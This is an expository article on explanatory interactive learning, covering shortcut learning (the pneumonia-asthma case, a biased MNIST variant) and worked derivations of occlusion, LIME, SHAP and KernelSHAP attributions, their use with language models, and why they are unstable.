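# Using LIME and SHAP explanations to align a model's reasons with human reasons in interactive learning

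## Right answers for wrong reasons, and the loop that tries to correct them

In explanatory interactive learning, a person training a machine-learning model sees each prediction with an explanation of which parts of the input produced it, and can correct both. Ordinary training provides only the right answers, so a model can learn to reach them for reasons that no expert would accept and that fail when circumstances change. The explanations usually come from LIME or SHAP, two techniques that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Researchers have tested the approach mostly on small classifiers and on text models about the size of BERT, a language model from 2018, and in many of their experiments a program stands in for the person.

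An early example of the problem comes from a medical project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up one weight per patient characteristic. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived, and guessing gives 0.5. The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules, and one of those rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

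The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to who could safely stay at home, because asthmatics who do not get that care run a much higher risk. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern, which the team could repair by changing a single weight. Nobody could read the neural network to check, but the team presumed that it had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, and kept the network away from patients mainly because it might have learned other patterns they didn't know about. That worry had some basis. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199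 patients. The model reproduced the asthma effect and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, which the original project had not noticed.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case as one of predicting hospital readmission. The original models predicted death, but the same lesson applies.

Asthma in this case is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. A feature is one property of the input, such as an age, a word or a pixel, and the label is the answer the model should give. The usual check, testing the model on held-back data, does not expose a shortcut because the held-back data contains it too. Ross and colleagues measured what happens when a shortcut stops predicting the label. They added a small grey square to one corner of every image in MNIST,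 a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. They used a small neural network as the classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. On the unaltered digits, the same kind of network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing.

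### Two rules that fit the same labels

More labels do not necessarily help, as a toy dataset made by Ross and colleagues shows. Each image is a grid of five by five pixels in four possible colours. In the first class, the four corner pixels share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. Images in the second class satisfy neither condition. Either the corner rule or the top-row rule alone therefore classifies every image correctly, so any measure of error that compares predictions with labels gives both rules the same score, however many labelled images there are. Only an image that satisfies one condition but not the other could distinguish the rules, and the dataset contains none.

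So the training method determines which rule the model learns. Ross and colleagues' small neural network learned the corner rule every time they retrained it from a new random start. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) gave the same problem to a linear classifier that favours solutions with few nonzero weights, and described each image by which pairs of pixels match in colour. That classifier tended towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer weights. Neither tendency depends on which rule is right. A person who knows which pixels matter could say so in one sentence, but she cannot convey it with a label.

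### One turn of the loop

Explanatory interactive learning usually builds on active learning, in which the system chooses which examples a person should label. Active learning suits work where labels are expensive, such as chemistry, where a label may require an experiment. In the pool-based form, the system starts with a few labelled examples and a large pool of unlabelled ones. It picks an example from the pool, asks for its label, adds the labelled example to the training set and refits the model, repeating until the budget runs out.

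The most common way to choose which example to ask about is uncertainty sampling, which picks the one the model is least certain about. *Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) traces the method to Lewis and Gale in 1994. The least certain example can be defined as the one whose most probable class has the lowest probability, the one with the smallest gap in probability between its two most probable classes, or the one with the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the classes). With two classes, all three definitions pick the example whose p is closest to ½, because if one class has probability p, the other has 1 − p.

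Uncertainty sampling offers little protection against shortcuts. If a model relies heavily on a shortcut, its probabilities will tend to be extreme wherever the shortcut is present, so uncertainty sampling seldom selects those examples for labelling. When it does select one, the label will usually agree with the shortcut. The problem is worse in the colour dataset, where every image in the pool fits both rules or neither, so no choice of queries could distinguish the rules.

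A local explanation describes why a model made one prediction, as opposed to how it behaves overall. LIME and SHAP produce feature attributions, which are local explanations that give each input feature a signed number for its contribution to the prediction. In their general form, both are model-agnostic, meaning they need only the model's inputs and outputs, so the pneumonia team could have used them on the neural network it could not interpret. A person's counterpart to an attribution is a human rationale, which consists of the features she marks, ranks or scores as the reasons for a label.

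Suppose the task is to sort newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity, as Ross and colleagues and Teso and Kersting both did. The system picks a post on which the current model is uncertain. The model guesses Christianity, and the explanation lists the words that counted most towards that guess, say "church", "service" and "13". (Ross and colleagues found that one of their models associated all three with Christianity.) The person reads the post, agrees with the label and strikes out "13", because a number has no bearing on the topic. This edit is a correction, meaning a statement that an explanation gives a feature the wrong importance. The system turns the correction into something the model can train on, for instance copies of the post with "13" replaced by another token and the label unchanged. Then it refits the model and picks the next post.

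Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. When the prediction and the explanation are both correct, the model is right for the right reasons and the person doesn't need to do anything. When the prediction is wrong, which they call wrong for the wrong reasons, the person supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, and isn't asked to correct the explanation. When the prediction is correct but the explanation is not, the model is right for the wrong reasons, and the person corrects the explanation. Ordinary active learning has no equivalent of this last case and would count it as a success.

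The scheme leaves out the case where a model is wrong for the right reasons, because Teso and Kersting hold that a wrong prediction necessarily comes with a wrong explanation. That seems too strong for explanations that only list relevant features. A model could rely on exactly the right features, such as the four corner pixels of a coloured image, but misjudge whether they match, and so give the wrong label with a correct list of features. In practice this probably matters little, since the person corrects the label either way. It may matter more that she doesn't correct the explanation when the label is wrong, even if it shows the feature that misled the model.

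### How the pieces came together

Researchers had developed parts of the loop before anyone put them together. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to highlight the phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, and trained a classifier to be less sure of its answer when one of those phrases was missing. At the largest training size, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. For three of the four annotators, adding them took roughly twice as long or somewhat less. The annotators never saw what the model relied on, so the teaching went only one way. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010), in *Explanatory Debugging*, proposed a two-way exchange. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine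 Learning*, tested one on 77 people who had half an hour to teach a program to tell messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Some of them saw the words behind each prediction and could add words, remove them or change their weights, while the others could only label messages. The first group ended with better classifiers, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.85 against 0.77. But the second group had labelled almost four times as many messages, and when the researchers rebuilt the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, that group's scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. The program used naive Bayes, a model simple enough to show to a user almost in full, and LIME removed the need for such a simple model. Phillips and colleagues applied LIME to active learning to show experts why a model was uncertain about an example, so that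 they could decide whether the model's question was worth answering. Teso and Kersting then let the person correct the explanation as well, although they tested this on simulated users who never made a mistake.

### Two assumptions

One assumption behind this approach is that explanations are faithful, meaning that they show what the model actually uses. Ross and colleagues say that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, making them match expert knowledge should also bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. If the explanations are not faithful, a person may correct a fault the model does not have, or approve a model whose real fault does not appear in the explanation.

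Ross and colleagues encountered a fault that LIME did not reveal. They joined measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours, so that both sets of features carried information about the label, and trained a small network on the result. Removing the four flower features from the test data cut average accuracy from 92% to 81%, so the network clearly depended on them. Yet the only feature LIME identified as important came from the tumour data. They suggest that this may be a pathological case, because LIME works best when it can mask a few meaningful chunks of the input, and these features were continuous numbers. But a doctor who looked at that explanation would have found nothing to object to. The survey *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* also warns that LIME and SHAP can give an imprecise picture of the model because they rely on random sampling. Teso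 and Kersting ran LIME ten times on each prediction and kept the features that came up most often.

The approach also assumes that the model should use the person's reasons. Plausibility, meaning how closely an explanation agrees with human rationales, is worth pursuing only as far as the rationales are good. People disagree about rationales even on easy material. Zaidan and colleagues had two paid students highlight rationales in the same film reviews, and the second student marked twice as much as the first. About 70% of the first student's highlights overlapped with the second's, but only 42% of the second's overlapped with the first's. In another pair, one annotator marked four passages as support for a favourable verdict, and the other marked at least part of each as support for an unfavourable one.

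Whether a model's reason is a good one depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths is better off with a model that includes the asthma effect, since asthmatics with pneumonia do survive more often under the care they get. The same effect is an error in a model that decides who gets that care. The data don't distinguish the two cases, so whoever corrects the explanation has to know what the model is for.

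She also needs a way to express the right reason, but the corrections in Teso and Kersting's experiments let her mark a feature only as irrelevant. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, and the records don't show this because treatment reversed its effect. A correction that pushed its weight to zero would make the model treat asthmatics like average patients, which is safer than before but still wrong. Caruana and colleagues' model was readable, so they could redraw its curve for asthma by hand to make asthma raise the predicted risk. It is harder to decide how far to raise it, because records in which most asthmatics got intensive care offer little help.

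## How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

A person who corrects an explanation is disputing a number, and different methods can give different numbers for the same prediction. A small made-up sentiment model can show why. It scores texts from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), giving "not bad" 0.8, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1, and a text with neither word 0.5. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP use only these four scores from the model.

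### Occlusion

Occlusion, the simplest of the three, replaces one feature with its background value and takes the change in output as that feature's attribution. Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, define it in effect as

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with bᵢ in place of xᵢ)

where f is the model, x is the input, xᵢ is its i-th feature, and b is the background input, the reference values that stand in for features treated as absent. In the sentiment example, an absent word is simply a deleted one. Deleting "not" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" gets 0.7. Deleting "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, so "bad" gets 0.4.

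The attribution of 0.4 for "bad" means only that the model scores "not bad" 0.4 higher than "not". A person who saw a positive attribution for "bad" might well think it was a mistake and correct it. The two attributions add up to 1.1, although "not bad" scores only 0.3 more than a text with neither word, because the words act together. Alone, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4, so if their effects simply added up, "not bad" would score 0. It actually scores 0.8, and removing either word removes that extra 0.8, so occlusion counts it in both attributions.

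Occlusion can also understate a word's importance. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word alone is enough for a score of 0.9. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the score, so both words get zero importance, as if the model had relied on neither.

### LIME

LIME removes many features at a time and summarises the results with a simple model. It first splits the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). The classifier itself may use less readable inputs, such as numerical vectors that represent words.

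LIME then makes altered copies of the input. For each copy it picks at random how many components to keep and which ones, and deletes the other words or greys out the other patches. It runs the model on every copy and records the output. Copies closer to the original get more weight. Finally it fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which components were present, and the coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. Formally, the explanation of an input x is the g that minimises

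L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies, and the symbols mean the following:

- z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as ones and zeros, with a one for each component still present.
- f(z) is the model's output on the copy, usually the probability of the class that needs explaining.
- g is the linear model, so g(z′) is a constant plus the coefficients of the components present in z′.
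- πₓ(z) is the proximity weight, exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance between the copy and the original, for instance cosine distance for text, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
- L is the weighted squared error, which measures how badly g imitates f near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g has more than K nonzero coefficients, so the explanation never lists more than K components.

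Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. They then fit the coefficients of the chosen components by ordinary least squares.

The sentiment model has only four possible copies, so LIME can use them all. If they have equal weight and the explanation may list both words, each coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

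- "not": (0.8 + 0.4)/2 − (0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
- "bad": (0.8 + 0.1)/2 − (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0

The constant is 0.3, so the linear model predicts 0.6 for "not bad" instead of the real score of 0.8. Its other three predictions are also off by 0.2, because it has no term for the two words together.

Real LIME weights the copies unequally. If each one-word text counts half as much as the full text and the empty text a quarter as much, the coefficients become about 0.43 and 0.13. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach the occlusion values, 0.7 and 0.4. A more local fit therefore depends more on the effect of removing a single word.

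Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that even the best linear model may fit poorly if the classifier is highly nonlinear near the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of components also limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, a list of image patches cannot show that the reason was the colour of the whole picture.

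When the components suit the problem, LIME can reveal a shortcut that the accuracy score doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier for newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

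### Shapley values

SHAP is based on a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. A feature's contribution depends on which features are already present, so the Shapley value averages it over all the orders in which features can be added.

The sentiment example has two orders. If "not" comes first, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.8, so "not" contributes −0.1 and "bad" contributes 0.4. If "bad" comes first, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.8, so "bad" contributes −0.4 and "not" contributes 0.7. The averages are

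- "not": (−0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.3
- "bad": (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0

With M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have background values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

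Shapley values always add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the model's output on the input and on the background. Adding the features one at a time, in any order, changes the output from f(b) to f(x), so the contributions in each order add up to that difference, and so do their averages. Here 0.3 + 0 = 0.8 − 0.5. Occlusion values need not add up to the difference, because each measures only a feature's contribution when it is added last. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore call occlusion a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, meaning a single set of other features.

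Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that LIME and several other methods explain a prediction with the same kind of model, a constant plus one number for each feature present. They then argued for Shapley values by proving that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. Local accuracy requires the explanation to match the model's output on the input. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. LIME with equal weights fails local accuracy in the example because it predicts 0.6 where the model returns 0.8.

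The proof doesn't specify how to treat absent features. Sarpong and Commey point out that different definitions of v give different Shapley values, each with the same guarantees. Lundberg and Lee average the output over plausible values of the missing features, while Michiels and colleagues use a single background input, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

A Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature either. The sentiment model responds strongly to "bad", but in opposite directions depending on whether "not" is there. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that a feature can also have a nonzero Shapley value when it plays no part in the output. In the paper's example, a model uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input whose feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 don't affect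 the output, but their exact Shapley values are generally not zero. This is because some orders add them before feature 6, when the calculation still averages over cases in which the model uses them. The paper reports that LIME has the same problem.

They treat this as a failure, and it can be one for someone correcting explanations, since she may strike out a feature that the model did not use on that input. But Shapley values compare the input with a background in which feature 6 could be positive, and features 3 and 4 matter to that comparison. Occlusion would give both of them zero because it keeps feature 6 at its real value.

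### KernelSHAP

The exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of features, and M features have 2ᴹ subsets. Twenty features already have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that number. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the proximity weight with

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

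where k is the number of features present in the copy and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, a copy that has one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that has two gets 1/8. KernelSHAP thus favours copies that are nearly empty as well as those that are nearly complete, while LIME favours only those close to the original.

The weight is infinite for the empty copy and the full one, so the regression must match the model exactly at both. Software can build those two conditions into the equations or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes, replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million.

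In the sentiment example, the two conditions fix the constant at 0.5 and make the attributions add up to 0.3. If "not" gets t, "bad" must get 0.3 − t. The other two copies have equal weights, so the regression minimises the sum of their squared errors:

- "not" alone: 0.4 − (0.5 + t) = −0.1 − t
- "bad" alone: 0.1 − (0.5 + 0.3 − t) = t − 0.7

The sum is smallest when t is halfway between −0.1 and 0.7, the contributions of "not" in the two orders. So t is again 0.3, and the value for "bad" is 0.

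LIME with equal weights gave the same answer only because there are two features. With three, the equal-weight regression averages a feature's contribution over the four possible sets of other features, counting each set as 1/4. The Shapley formula counts the empty and full sets as 1/3 each and the two single-feature sets as 1/6 each. In game theory, the equal-weight average is called the Banzhaf value, and *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that several choices of regression weights produce known solutions of this kind. The choice matters most when features interact. According to *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of KernelSHAP, LIME's usual weights and the Shapley weights divide interaction effects quite differently.

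With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a random sample of copies, so its results are estimates. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and one using only three of its hundred. It reached similar accuracy with fewer model queries than averaging over random feature orders.

They also tested which method people agree with. In one test, 52 people read about three men who together earned $1 for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5, and the participants divided the credit among them. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. Occlusion, which was not part of the test, would give 1, 0 and 0, since the others would still have earned $4 without the best man. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods in the study, which included LIME. But the participants had to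 divide a fixed total, which is the problem Shapley values were designed to solve. Marking the important words in a review is a different task, so the result may not carry over to it.

### One model, different questions

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

All of these numbers are valid, but they measure different things. Occlusion shows how much removing one word from this text would change the score. Shapley values divide the difference in score between this text and an empty one among the words. LIME gives the slopes of the linear model that best approximates the classifier on altered copies of the text. A person who corrects the attribution for "bad" needs to know which measure she is looking at. If she thinks that "bad" helps to make "not bad" positive, she could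 accept occlusion's 0.4 and reject SHAP's 0, although both describe the same behaviour.

The methods agree for a linear model, f(x) = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ. Replacing xᵢ with its background value bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), regardless of the other features. This is the occlusion value. It is also the Shapley value, because the contribution is the same in every order. If a risk score rises by 0.02 for each year of age, both methods give age a value of 0.4 for a 70-year-old patient when the background age is 50. If the sentiment model were additive, with "not" worth −0.1 and "bad" worth −0.4, all three methods would return those numbers.

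Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, the sum it computes before converting the result to a probability. The identity holds for the log-odds but not in general for the probability, so even with a simple classifier, the explanation depends on which output one explains.

### The price of treating the model as a black box

All three methods work on any model that returns a number. A team can replace a random forest with a neural network and keep the same explanation screen, or explain a model that its owner offers only as an online service. Methods that use a model's internals work on fewer kinds of model but are often much faster. TreeSHAP, for example, computes exact Shapley values for collections of decision trees without going through every subset of features.

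A method that cannot see a model's internals has to query the model for every piece of information. Occlusion needs one query for each feature plus one for the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction from Inception, an image network from Google, took about ten minutes. In an interactive session, the person has to wait for an explanation at every turn.

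The queries also use inputs that may never occur in practice, such as a review containing only the word "not". Sarpong and Commey describe two features that are always equal in the data. Any method that changes only one of them runs the model on an impossible input, and the training data doesn't determine what the model should do with it. The attribution may then reflect how the model handles impossible inputs, which matters little to a user who will never give it such inputs.

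*LIME-LLM* (2026) addresses this for text by using a language model to fill the gaps, producing one version for each pattern of missing words. The sentences are more natural, but the new words can also affect the classifier, so a change in its output may not come from the removal alone.

Random copies of an input can also miss the boundary where the model's prediction switches from one class to another. If the input lies far from this boundary, nearly all the copies get the same label, and a linear model can match those labels without resembling the boundary. *ABLE*, a method from Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), searches for pairs of points just on either side of the boundary and fits the linear model to those. On 16 of 18 small neural networks trained on tables of data, it imitated the network near the input better than LIME and three of its variants.

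### Large language models

All these calculations need a numeric output, but a large language model usually returns text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several functions, called scalarizers, that convert the text to a number. A common choice, used in *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), is to measure how similar the answer to a shortened prompt is to the answer to the full prompt. The attribution then shows which parts of the prompt keep the answer close to the original. This may not be what the user wants to know, because an answer can reverse its conclusion while keeping most of its wording.

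For a classification task, the model can write down the probability that LIME or SHAP then explains. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters classified rows of financial data and wrote down a probability for the positive class, which was explained with SHAP. Such an explanation applies to the written probability and doesn't directly show how the model arrived at it. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) instead fits a LIME-like regression to show how including or leaving out parts of a prompt affects the model's performance.

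When a model samples its answers at random, it can score the same text differently each time, a problem ordinary classifiers don't have. In the Shapley calculation, the score for "not" alone enters twice, once when "not" joins the empty text and once when "bad" joins "not". Suppose the model returned 0.4 the first time and 0.5 the second. "Not" would still get 0.3, but "bad" would get (−0.4 + 0.3)/2 = −0.05, and the total would be 0.25 instead of 0.3. Naudot and colleagues store and reuse the result for each subset, which restores the correct sum. But the stored results are still random draws, so a fresh run can produce different attributions that also add up correctly.

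The amount of computation also grows quickly, because every query now generates text. One way to reduce it is to use larger units. For a prompt of 20 sentences and 400 words, occlusion needs 21 queries by sentence and 401 by word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with large units and move to smaller ones, using methods whose number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of units. However, larger units give a person less to correct, because she can't tell which word in a highlighted sentence was the problem.

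Another remedy is to calculate less. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* uses a SHAP estimator that averages over a few orderings of the features, with a setting that cut model calls fivefold. Naudot and colleagues also test a window that slides along the prompt. The method computes Shapley values for the units inside the window while everything outside stays in place, then averages each unit's values over all the windows that contain it. This is the same as occlusion when the window is one unit long, and the same as the full Shapley calculation when it covers the whole prompt. For 20 sentences and a window of three, the method needs at most 18 × 8 = 144 distinct queries, compared with more than a million for the exact calculation. However, the attributions may not add up to the change in output, and two units that contribute equally can get different values.

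Some methods avoid most of the queries by explaining a stand-in for the language model. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values for individual tokens, the word fragments that language models process, but it does so for a nearest-neighbour model, which looks up similar stored cases. How well the values describe the language model depends on how closely the two models agree.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a stand-in for the language model to distinguish its real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones. They then use the stand-in to train a small network that picks out the prompt sentences behind any chosen sentence of the answer. Once trained, the network needs no further queries to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not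 causal. It can show that a prompt sentence and an answer sentence tend to go together, but finding out whether the answer would change without the prompt sentence still requires deleting it and running the language model again.

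## Why LIME and SHAP explanations are unstable

LIME can return different lists of words when run twice on the same newsgroup post and classifier, so a person who corrects one of those lists may be correcting a chance result. An explanation is stable if it changes little when someone recomputes it or changes something irrelevant. LIME and SHAP explanations can be unstable for several largely separate reasons, and using more samples fully removes only one of them.

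| What varies | What stays the same | Do more samples help? |
|---|---|---|
| The random copies of the input | Model, input and settings | Yes, but slowly |
| The kernel width | Model and input | No, and a narrow kernel needs more of them |
| The background input | Model and input | Only where the background is itself a random sample |
| The encoding of a feature | The trained model and the case it describes | No |
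| Small details of the input | Model and settings | No |
| The model, after retraining | Input and settings | No |
| The explanation method | Model and input | No |

### Sampling noise

Because LIME and KernelSHAP draw their altered copies at random, a new random seed gives new numbers. The "not bad" model shows how large the effect can be when the sample is tiny. It scores "not bad" 0.8, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. Suppose a run of LIME draws the full text and only two of the other three. A constant and two coefficients can match any three of these scores exactly, so the result depends on which text is missing:

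- Without the empty text, "not" gets 0.7 and "bad" gets 0.4.
- Without "not" alone, "not" gets 0.7 and "bad" gets −0.4.
- Without "bad" alone, "not" gets −0.1 and "bad" gets 0.4.

A large sample contains all four texts in nearly constant proportions, so the coefficients stabilize. The error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

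Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise on a random forest that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people several times and changed only the random seed. When the absolute attributions in each explanation add up to 1, LIME's attribution for age typically moved by 0.0044 between two runs, and KernelSHAP's by 0.0009. KernelSHAP's rankings of the features were almost identical from run to run, with a median Spearman correlation of 0.997. LIME's were a little less so, at 0.944. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are the same.)

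This was an easy case, since 12 features have only 4,096 subsets and each KernelSHAP run sampled 1,500 times. Longer inputs are harder. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, studied records of business and hospital processes, where each input is a sequence of events. They took ten cases from each of 22 datasets and ran LIME and KernelSHAP ten times on every case. They turned each explanation into a list by adding events in order of importance until those events were enough to settle the prediction. They then compared the lists using the Variable Stability Index, which Visani and colleagues proposed for LIME in 2020 and which equals 1 when every run gives the same list.

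For a small neural network, LIME's stability scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.96, with the lowest on a dataset whose cases averaged 152 events. Across the datasets, LIME's stability fell as the cases got longer, with a correlation of −0.66, but for boosted decision trees the correlation was only −0.16. With the neural network, KernelSHAP scored between 0.23 and 1 on ten of the datasets and ran out of memory on the other twelve. The step that builds the lists also affects these scores, so they don't measure only noise in the attributions. Still, a film review of several hundred words is more like these long sequences than like a census record of 12 features.

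### The kernel width

The kernel width controls how much less weight LIME gives to distant copies. When all four texts in the "not bad" example had equal weight, "bad" got a coefficient of 0. If the full text instead has a weight of 1, each one-word text 0.5 and the empty text 0.1, the coefficients become 0.54 for "not" and 0.24 for "bad". The change in weights makes "bad" appear important rather than irrelevant, even though the model and the text are the same.

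Sampling doesn't cause this, because the fit uses every possible copy. No linear model fits all four scores exactly, so LIME's predictions must be wrong for at least one copy, and the weights affect how large the error is on each. With the new weights, LIME predicts 0.75 for the full text, close to the real 0.8, but −0.03 for the empty text, whose real score is 0.5, because errors on the empty text now count very little in the fit.

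Amoukou and Brunel cite a 2020 theoretical analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg showing that changing one of LIME's parameters can make the coefficient of an important feature vanish.

A narrow kernel also makes sampling noise worse. Khadka and colleagues give the example of a width of 0.25, at which copies only slightly further away lose most of their weight. If 100 of 5,000 copies have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.001, the regression has about as much information as it would get from 110 equally weighted copies, even though the system has made 5,000 queries. More queries would reduce the noise, but they would not show whether 0.24 or 0 is the better number for "bad", because the narrower kernel covers texts within a word or so of the original, while the wider one covers texts with any number of words missing.

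### The background input

SHAP needs a background input where LIME needs a kernel width, and the choice of background changes the attributions even when they are calculated exactly. For the risk score that rises by 0.02 for each year of age, SHAP gave a 70-year-old's age an attribution of 0.4 when the background age was 50. The attribution would be 0 with a background age of 70 and −0.2 with a background age of 80. A doctor who sees the 0 might conclude that the model ignores age and try to correct it, although the model gives age the same weight in all three cases. Occlusion attributions depend on the chosen background in the same way.

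Many teams use a random sample of training examples as the background and average over them. This adds noise, which a larger sample reduces. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, the average age of 40 random patients has a standard error of about 2.2 years, so the attribution for age would typically vary by about 0.04 between such samples. But a larger sample doesn't help a team decide whether to compare a patient with all patients, healthy ones or others of the same age.

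The background should also consist of inputs that could exist. Patel used 40 real people from the training data rather than a few averaged ones, because the data represent occupation as a whole-number code. The average of two codes may not be a valid code, and the forest would have treated the averaged person as having no occupation.

### How the data represent a feature

A model can receive age as a number of years or as a band such as 40 to 49, and the choice is usually made for reasons unrelated to explanations. To test how this choice affects explanations, Patel trained the census forest once and did not change it afterwards. A filter then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before the forest received it. The filter used three, five or ten bands, either equally wide or with about equal numbers of people in them. With three bands of equal width, the forest received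 an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

Changing the encoding moved SHAP's attribution for age by more than the noise between runs in all six settings. The typical change was 2.4 times the noise with ten equally filled bands and 59 times with three equally wide ones. LIME's change exceeded its own noise in only two settings, both with three bands. Patel compared encodings under the same random seed, so LIME may still have responded to the encoding in the other four, but running it again would have changed the attribution at least as much as the new encoding did.

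The predictions showed little sign of these changes. At most 5.8% of people changed class, and the forest's AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 with exact ages. Yet depending on the setting, between 45% and 94% of people kept their predicted class while SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it would in 95% of reruns. The order of the features was much more stable, and the typical person's top three stayed the same in every setting. The encoding therefore matters more to someone judging whether age counts for too much than to someone removing irrelevant features from a short list.

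The change is not necessarily all due to SHAP. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, applying the filter is equivalent to rounding the ages of both the person and the background and then explaining the original forest. KernelSHAP therefore explains a 40-year-old as if she were 29.2, and the forest may really treat those two ages differently. Some of the gap between LIME and SHAP may also come from how they are defined. When the model's output changes, some Shapley values must change to keep the sum correct, while LIME can keep its coefficients the same and change only the constant.

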